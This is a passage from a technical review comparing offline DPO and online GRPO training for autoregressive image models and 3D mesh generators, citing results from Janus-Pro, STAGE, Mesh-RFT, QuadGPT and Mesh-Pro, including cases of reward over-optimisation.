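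Tong and colleagues also tested three of the scorers without training the model, by generating four images for each GenEval prompt and keeping the one the scorer rated highest. This gave 82.14 with HPS, 82.41 with ImageReward and 84.49 with UnifiedReward. The scorers ranked in the same order when used to train the model with either DPO or GRPO. Three scorers are too few to establish a rule, but this test takes little compute and can be used to compare reward models before training.

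All three scores are also higher than any GenEval score that Tong and colleagues achieved by training. Selecting the best of four images means generating about four times as much for every request, whereas training is done only once. Even so, the result shows that Janus-Pro could already produce better images than it usually did, and that neither method made it do so reliably.

### Why online training can damage an image model

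Long runs of GRPO can make an autoregressive image model worse at drawing. Ma and colleagues found that Janus-Pro gradually lost its ability to draw familiar objects, such as bicycles, when they trained it with a high learning rate and a weak KL penalty.

One problem for GRPO is that images generated from the same prompt tend to look alike. Suppose two pictures show different bicycles against the same blue sky, and the first scores higher. GRPO makes every token in the first picture more likely and every token in the second less likely, including those for nearly identical patches of sky. The updates for the sky conflict and teach the model nothing about bicycles.

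STAGE compares the codebook vectors at the same position in different images. If a token closely resembles those in images with the opposite advantage, STAGE reduces its advantage and strengthens its KL penalty. The update then concentrates on the parts of the picture that differ.

DPO may face a similar problem, because the two images in a pair can also share a background. In Razin and colleagues' text experiments, pairs with similar internal representations caused the most likelihood displacement. Tong and colleagues do not report whether the chosen images became less likely.

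The other cause is that simple rules often give different images the same score. When Ma and colleagues used GenEval's rules as the reward, an image could pass if it contained the requested objects, even if they were badly drawn. The policy's entropy then fluctuated during training, and the policy drifted quickly from the reference model.

STAGE adds a bonus to the highest-scoring images in each group:

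$$R_{\text{bonus}} = \frac{0.4}{1 + (H_{\text{ref}} - H_\theta)^2}$$

Here $H_{\text{ref}}$ and $H_\theta$ are the average token entropies of the reference and the current policy on that image. The bonus is 0.4 when the two match and 0.2 when they differ by 1. When all eight images in a group pass, the bonus breaks ties by favouring those on which the policy is about as uncertain as the reference.

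Ma and colleagues trained Janus-Pro for 1,600 steps with the GenEval reward. They also measured ImageReward, which played no part in this training:

| Training | GenEval | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| GRPO | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| GRPO with the entropy bonus | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| STAGE (both changes) | 0.88 | 0.80 |

Ordinary GRPO raised the score it was training on but lowered the other, an example of reward over-optimisation. STAGE improved both scores, and its best checkpoint reached 0.89 on GenEval. STAGE also transferred better to T2I-CompBench, where the average over the six categories rose from about 38.9 to 44.5 with ordinary GRPO and 47.1 with STAGE.

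The damage depended on the reward. When Ma and colleagues trained with a mixture of human-preference, object-detection and question-answering scores, ordinary GRPO raised ImageReward from 0.76 to 0.93, and reweighting the tokens raised it only slightly further, to 0.98. For text inside images, they used a reward based on the number of edits needed to correct the text. The text score rose from 0.21 to 0.46 with ordinary GRPO and to 0.49 with reweighting.

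Reweighting can reduce the variety of images, particularly when the subject stands out strongly from its background. In other cases, variety increased, which Ma and colleagues attribute to the trained model staying closer to the original. They did not compare STAGE with DPO, so their results show that online training can be improved, but not that it beats offline training.

### Changing the penalty for drift

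The KL penalty is another possible way to protect variety. *Balancing Performance and Diversity in GRPO Autoregressive Text-to-Image Post-Training* (Chiang, Duan et al., 2026) compared three penalties on LlamaGen and Janus-7B, with HPS as the reward. Reverse KL, the usual penalty, averages over the policy's outputs. Forward KL averages over the reference model's outputs, and Jensen-Shannon divergence compares both distributions with their average.

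In their version of GRPO, the penalty changes each token's advantage:

$$\hat A = A - \eta f'(w)$$

Here $w$ is the token's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The amount subtracted, before multiplying by $\eta$, is:

| Penalty | $f'(w)$ | Half as likely ($w = 0.5$) | Unchanged ($w = 1$) | Twice as likely ($w = 2$) |
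|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | $\log w + 1$ | 0.31 | 1.00 | 1.69 |
| Forward KL | $-1/w$ | −2.00 | −1.00 | −0.50 |
| Jensen-Shannon | $\log \frac{2w}{1+w}$ | −0.41 | 0.00 | 0.29 |

Chiang and colleagues argue that Jensen-Shannon is better balanced because it does not change a token's advantage when the token's probability has not changed. The other two penalties still subtract a constant from the advantage in that case. But because the probabilities must add up to 1, subtracting the same constant for every sampled token has no effect on average and only adds noise.

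The difference in the penalties' strength may matter more. Near $w = 1$, the Jensen-Shannon term changes half as fast as the other two. If $\eta$ was the same in every run, as the otherwise identical settings suggest, the Jensen-Shannon runs penalised drift less. Comparing the penalties at the same distance from the reference would show whether their shape matters too.

Jensen-Shannon gave the best or joint-best quality score in 16 of 24 comparisons, but the differences were small. On one set of prompts, for example, Janus-7B scored 1.071 on ImageReward with Jensen-Shannon, 1.057 with reverse KL and 1.041 with forward KL.

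Which method produced more varied images depends on the measure. Ordinary reverse KL produced the most varied images in four of six comparisons using LPIPS, which estimates how different two images look. The largest gap between the two methods on LlamaGen was 0.559 for reverse KL against 0.544 for Jensen-Shannon. Jensen-Shannon scored highest in seven of 12 cases on entropy measures, which reflect the range of pixel values. The comparison omits the models before GRPO training, so readers cannot tell how much variety GRPO itself removed.

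### What released models use

Developers increasingly treat offline and online training as complementary. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (Wu, Yang et al., 2026) reviews ten technical reports on image models published between April 2025 and April 2026. The survey found that all ten systems included a reinforcement learning stage, counting DPO as reinforcement learning, and that the field had settled on combining DPO with GRPO. LongCat-Image, for instance, used DPO and a GRPO variant called MPO. Developers had not agreed on one version of GRPO, and the survey lists at least seven variants.

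Most of this evidence comes from diffusion and flow models. Wu and colleagues class two of the ten systems, HunyuanImage 3.0 and LongCat-Next, as autoregressive. But according to the *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* (2025), HunyuanImage 3.0 predicts only its text tokens one at a time and generates images by diffusion. This leaves LongCat-Next as the only one of the ten that generates images as discrete tokens.

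*LongCat-Next* (2026) describes a model that uses a single autoregressive objective for text, images and audio. Its tokeniser represents each block of 28 by 28 pixels with eight codes, so a 560 by 560 pixel image needs 3,200 codes. According to Wu and colleagues, the model's developers argue that GRPO is better suited to models that generate discrete tokens than to flow models, because each token is chosen from a finite list. Flow models normally follow a deterministic path from noise to image, so GRPO needs added randomness to explore alternatives.

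Other autoregressive image models have used each method separately. *UniRL* (2025) notes that Emu3 used DPO, but chose GRPO for its own experiments, partly to avoid preparing pairs in advance.

*X-Omni* (2025) gives an image-specific reason for online training. Its autoregressive model passes tokens to a diffusion decoder, which may receive combinations unlike those it was trained on. GRPO rewards token sequences that the decoder can turn into good images. Self-generated DPO pairs could have the same effect, since their scores also come from decoded images, but they would not cover new mistakes that appear as the policy changes.

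## Which works better for generating 3D meshes?

*Mesh-Pro* provides the most direct comparison. Online training produced better meshes than offline training, but only after a warm-up stage that closely resembled offline training. Earlier mesh generators relied on offline DPO, partly because meshes take a long time to generate.

### What makes a good mesh

Most of these models take a point cloud as their prompt, which is a set of points sampled from the surface of a shape. The shape often comes from another generator as a dense mesh with hundreds of thousands of irregular triangles, which is hard to edit or animate. The model must generate a mesh of the same shape with far fewer faces, placed as an artist would place them.

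A good mesh has a closed surface, matches the input shape and has regular faces. Game and animation studios prefer four-sided faces, or quads, because continuous strips of quads bend smoothly when a character moves.

Two distances measure how well a mesh matches its input. The Chamfer distance is computed by sampling points from both surfaces and averaging the distance from each point to the nearest one on the other surface. The Hausdorff distance is the largest of these distances. If 999 points are off by 0.001 and one, on a missing finger, is off by 0.2, the Chamfer distance is about 0.0012, which barely reflects the missing finger, but the Hausdorff distance is 0.2. Distances from different papers are not comparable. Four papers that test the baseline model BPT on generated shapes report Chamfer distances between 0.109 and 0.162 for it.

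In a closed surface, every edge belongs to two faces, so an edge with only one face may be the rim of a hole. But objects made of several parts can have such open edges without being damaged. *Mesh-Pro* therefore casts simulated rays at the mesh from six directions. A ray from outside should hit the front of a face, and if it hits the back, it has probably passed through a hole. The broken ratio is the share of meshes in which more than 1% of hits are on the back of a face. At this threshold, 22% of the finished model's meshes counted as broken, compared with 7% at a threshold of 5% and 1% at a threshold of 10%.

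The quad ratio is the share of faces that are quads. A high ratio does not guarantee a good mesh. In *QuadGPT*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested QuadriFlow, an older program whose output was all quads. Experts ranked it last of six methods on artist-made shapes, partly because it often failed to produce a mesh.

Expert rankings capture qualities that the other measures miss, but their scores can't be compared across tables because they depend on which methods are ranked together. With seven methods, the best output gets 6 points and the worst gets 0. The finished Mesh-Pro model averaged 5.2 when ranked among seven systems, 3.5 among six training variants and 2.4 among four.

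### Why generation is slow

Meshes take many more tokens to represent than images from Janus-Pro and, unlike those images, vary widely in length. Mesh-Pro uses 12 tokens per face and was trained on meshes of 500 to 20,000 faces, or 6,000 to 240,000 tokens. At 310 tokens per second, it would take about 20 seconds to generate the shortest of these and about 13 minutes to generate the longest.

Differences in mesh size slow down synchronous online training. Suppose four GPUs generate meshes of 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 and 20,000 faces, and generation time is proportional to the number of faces. The first three GPUs have to wait for the fourth to finish, so on average the four are busy only 42.5% of the time.

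Offline training also requires generating meshes, but only once. *Mesh-RFT* (2025) describes an offline run in which 64 GPUs took about two days to generate 80,000 candidate meshes. Scoring them took less than an hour on one machine, and DPO took eight hours on 64 GPUs.

Long meshes also use a lot of memory during training, so developers usually train on windows cut from the full sequence. QuadGPT and Mesh-Pro use windows of 36,864 tokens, or about 3,000 faces.

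### Offline pairs from people and programs

For DeepMesh (March 2025), Zhao and colleagues generated two meshes for each input and discarded the pair if both had a high Chamfer distance. If only one had a low distance, it became the chosen mesh. If both did, volunteers picked the more attractive one. This gave 5,000 pairs.

On 100 test shapes, DPO reduced the Chamfer distance from 0.100 to 0.088 and the Hausdorff distance from 0.186 to 0.171. The improvement in appearance was less clear. In a user study that included two older systems, the model got 37% of the votes with DPO and 34% without it.

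*Mesh-RFT* used programs instead of volunteers to compare meshes. Its model generated eight meshes for each of 10,000 inputs, which gave 28 possible pairs per input. A mesh counted as chosen only if it beat the other on all three measures: the share of open edges, the Hausdorff distance and a topology score, which rates how well the triangles would merge into regular quads. If the three measures were unrelated, about a quarter of the pairs would have a chosen mesh.

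The better mesh in a pair can still be worse in places, so *Mesh-RFT* also labels individual faces. A face is good if it merges with a neighbour into a well-shaped quad. The loss counts only the good faces of the chosen mesh and only the bad faces of the rejected one.

This loss also adds the token probabilities instead of multiplying them. If training raises the probability of every good token from 0.50 to 0.55, the log-ratio is 0.095 for a mesh of any size. In ordinary DPO, it would be 95 for 1,000 tokens and 953 for 10,000. Adding the probabilities removes much of the effect of length, but the loss no longer follows from DPO's derivation.

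The results on 100 dense test meshes separate the effect of better pairs from that of face labels:

| Training | Hausdorff distance | Topology score | Open edges (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.320 | 76.5 | 0.33 |
| DPO, pairs chosen by Hausdorff distance | 0.292 | 75.7 | 0.28 |
| DPO, pairs chosen by all three measures | 0.263 | 77.9 | 0.23 |
| The same pairs, with face labels | 0.241 | 79.4 | 0.15 |

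*Mesh-RFT* reports a Hausdorff distance 17.4% lower than with ordinary DPO, but the baseline is the second row, where the pairs did not account for topology. Compared with ordinary DPO on the same pairs that *Mesh-RFT* used, face labels reduced the distance by 8.2%. Most of the total reduction came from DPO on the better pairs.

QuadGPT generates quads directly instead of generating triangles and merging them. Liu and colleagues built about 2,000 preference pairs from 500 dense meshes. In each pair, the chosen mesh must have longer strips of quads and fewer fractures. A program finds each strip by crossing a quad to the opposite edge, entering the next quad and repeating until the strip ends. A window cut from a mesh always has an unfinished upper edge, so the program counts only open faces below the level that the model has reached as fractures.

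DPO on windows increased the quad ratio from 72% to 80% and reduced the Chamfer distance from 0.065 to 0.057. A version that penalised only fractures reached a quad ratio of 78% and a Chamfer distance of 0.061. Ordinary DPO on whole meshes was limited to training pairs of simple shapes with few faces, and it worsened the Chamfer distance to 0.073. The policy had to generate much more complex meshes than those in its training pairs, which may explain the decline.

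Liu and colleagues chose offline DPO for its simplicity and stability, and suggested online methods as a next step. Their results, like those for DeepMesh and Mesh-RFT, show that offline training can improve a mesh model, but they don't show whether online training would have improved it more.

### Skeletons and seams

Developers used similar methods for later steps in preparing a mesh. To animate a character, an artist gives it a skeleton of joints and bones, which a model can generate as a sequence of tokens. In *Auto-Connect*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) generated four skeletons for each mesh and compared them with the artist's skeleton. They gave each one up to three points for the position of its joints and bones and up to two for how they were connected.

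They kept pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.5, unless both scores were below 3. This left 14,000 pairs, and the loss gave more weight to those with larger score differences. The average error in joint position fell from 2.70% to 2.57%, and precision rose from 84.2% to 85.3%. The loss also included an SFT term on the artists' skeletons, so part of this small gain may come from additional SFT.

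Another step is to cut the surface along seams so that it can lie flat for painting. Too few cuts distort the surface, while too many leave it in scattered pieces. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SeamCrafter*, generated five sets of seams for each mesh. They built 4,000 pairs in which the chosen set caused less distortion and produced fewer pieces. They also tried choosing pairs by only one of these measures. On 100 AI-generated objects, the results were:

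| Pairs chosen by | Distortion | Number of pieces |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 13.65 | 45.1 |
| Distortion alone | 2.18 | 127.2 |
| Number of pieces alone | 72.80 | 22.7 |
| Both | 10.63 | 33.7 |

Optimising either measure alone greatly worsened the other. This is reward over-optimisation, and it happened with a fixed dataset, without any online search for flaws in the scorer. When both measures were optimised, DPO also reduced distortion and the number of pieces on the other three benchmarks.

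### How Mesh-Pro trains online

Mesh-Pro's team overlaps with QuadGPT's. Mesh-Pro used 64 GPUs to generate meshes and 32 to train the policy, and ran for a day on 700 input shapes. The generating GPUs loaded newer weights only between meshes, so each mesh came from a single set of weights. Mesh-Pro then cut each mesh at four random points to give windows for training.

Training is semi-online because the trainer uses the stored windows repeatedly, then saves a new policy and discards the outdated data. The developers recommend using each stored example 8 to 64 times on average.

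On the same hardware, this system completed the same number of training steps about 3.75 times as fast as synchronous online training. It was not necessarily faster than offline training.

The reward is zero if the ray test finds a damaged face in the window or if the Hausdorff distance is 0.1 or more. Otherwise it is

$$R = 0.1\,N_{\text{rings}} + N_{\text{lines}}^2$$

where rings are strips of quads that return to their starting point and lines are strips that end. Lines dominate this formula. Going from 10 lines to 11 adds 21 points, while another ring adds 0.1. The formula can also favour finer meshes. A flat grid of 10 by 10 quads has 20 lines and scores 400, while a grid of 20 by 20 over the same area has 40 lines and scores 1,600.

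The developers acknowledge that the policy may exploit this reward late in training, for example by arranging faces unnaturally around joints. They plan to train a reward model on human feedback.

### A ranking loss with reward weights

Mesh-Pro's loss, advantage-guided ranking preference optimisation (ARPO), starts from the Plackett-Luce ranking loss. It weights each choice in the ranking by how far that mesh's reward exceeds the lowest in the group:

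$$A_i = \frac{R_i - R_{\min}}{\sum_j (R_j - R_{\min})}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{ARPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{K} A_i \log \frac{e^{\hat r(x,y_i)}}{\sum_{j=i}^{K} e^{\hat r(x,y_j)}}\right]$$

The meshes are ordered from best to worst, and $\hat r$ is DPO's implicit reward. When a group has two meshes with different rewards, their weights are 1 and 0, and the loss equals DPO's.

Mesh-Pro uses groups of four. Suppose their rewards are 10, 6, 4 and 0. The weights are then 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0. The next table shows how strongly three losses push each mesh's log-probability up or down at the first update, when the policy still matches the reference. The figures are scaled so that the push on the best mesh is 1, and they leave out GRPO's length factor and KL term:

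| Reward | ARPO weight | Ranking loss without weights | ARPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | +1.00 | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| 6 | 0.3 | +0.56 | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| 4 | 0.2 | −0.11 | −0.33 | −0.20 |
| 0 | 0 | −1.44 | −0.87 | −1.00 |

Without weights, the ranking loss pushes hardest against the worst mesh, whereas ARPO pushes hardest towards the best one. ARPO's first update is nearly the same as GRPO's. It differs from GRPO later because its updates, like DPO's, shrink as the policy learns the ranking.

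### Did online training make the difference?

*Mesh-Pro* compares several offline and online versions of the same starting model. The table leaves out the expert rankings, which come from two separate comparisons:

| Training | Chamfer distance | Hausdorff distance | Broken (%) | Quads (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.034 | 0.103 | 24 | 55 |
| Offline DPO | 0.032 | 0.102 | 23 | 70 |
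| Offline ranking of four, no weights | 0.030 | 0.097 | 24 | 73 |
| Online ARPO, no warm-up | 0.033 | 0.103 | 23 | 74 |
| Online DPO | 0.028 | 0.093 | 23 | 75 |
| Online GRPO | 0.033 | 0.096 | 23 | 68 |
| Online ARPO, with warm-up | 0.028 | 0.090 | 22 | 81 |

The two DPO rows give the closest comparison of offline and online training with the same loss. Offline DPO raised the quad ratio by 15 points and online DPO raised it by 20. Offline DPO barely improved the distances, while online DPO reduced the Hausdorff distance by about 10%. Online DPO presumably included the warm-up, since the developers describe the settings for the three online losses as identical.

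Without the warm-up, online ARPO reached 74% quads, compared with 73% for an offline ranking loss that lacked ARPO's weights, but it did worse on both distances. Adding the weights to the offline loss reduced its Chamfer distance to 0.029, which was also better than the 0.033 for online ARPO without the warm-up. *Mesh-Pro*'s claim that online training beat offline training on every measure is therefore true only with the warm-up.

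In the warm-up, the trainer makes 2,000 updates before sending new weights to the generating GPUs, so all the meshes it learns from come from the starting model, as in offline training with self-generated data. The best result therefore came from an offline stage followed by a semi-online one, much like the order that worked best for the smaller Apertus 1.5 model. A cleaner test would train two copies of the warmed-up model for equally long, one on meshes from the starting model and one on newly generated meshes.

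GRPO's weak result may be partly due to its settings. The developers attribute it to inefficient exploration and slow convergence, but a learning rate that suits ARPO may not suit GRPO. Because the two losses have similar first updates, a separate search for GRPO's settings is worthwhile.

The broken ratio hardly changed, even though damaged windows received no reward. If the test set had 100 meshes, the standard error would be about 4 points, twice the difference between the starting and final models.

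The finished model also beat QuadGPT on every measure, but online training explains little of its lead in geometry. On dense meshes, QuadGPT had a Chamfer distance of 0.059, and 50% of its meshes were broken. Before online training, Mesh-Pro's model already had a Chamfer distance of 0.034, and 24% of its meshes were broken. Much of that improvement probably came from a new way of turning quads into tokens.

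The effect of online training also depended on the choice of tokens. In a model that used an earlier token scheme, ARPO raised the quad ratio from 72% to 80%, but it also increased the Hausdorff distance from 0.122 to 0.160 and the share of broken meshes from 38% to 46%. Experts still ranked the ARPO-trained version higher. Offline DPO had improved both the quad ratio and the distances for QuadGPT, so online training is not always the safer way to obtain more quads.

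### Later work on 3D generation

Offline DPO remained in use after Mesh-Pro. In *BrickAnything*, Ni, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained an autoregressive model to build shapes from toy bricks. The model generated six structures for each shape, and a program scored them on how closely they matched the shape and how stable they were. The least stable brick determined the stability score, since one weak point can bring down the whole structure. Ni, Yan and colleagues kept pairs whose rewards differed by at least 0.2 and whose better structure scored at least 1 out of 3. As in Auto-Connect, they gave more weight to pairs with larger differences and added an SFT term.

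Flow-based generators can also be trained online. Zhou, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Flow Matching Reinforcement for 3D Mesh Generation via Dynamic Homing Optimization*, trained one asynchronously, with Gemini 3.1 Pro scoring each object from six rendered views. Their loss moves the path that led to a poor object towards a better one, rather than only pushing the model away from the poor one. It outperformed losses modelled on DPO and GRPO, but that comparison tested the choice of loss and doesn't show whether new data helps.

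*PostMesh* trains on meshes generated from 1,000 inputs, then refreshes its data only once, by repeating the process with 1,000 new inputs. Its DPO term can improve even if the model's errors on the chosen and rejected meshes both grow, as long as the error on the rejected ones grows more. This resembles likelihood displacement in autoregressive models. *PostMesh* adds a term that directly reduces the error on chosen meshes, but the single run without it was inconclusive.
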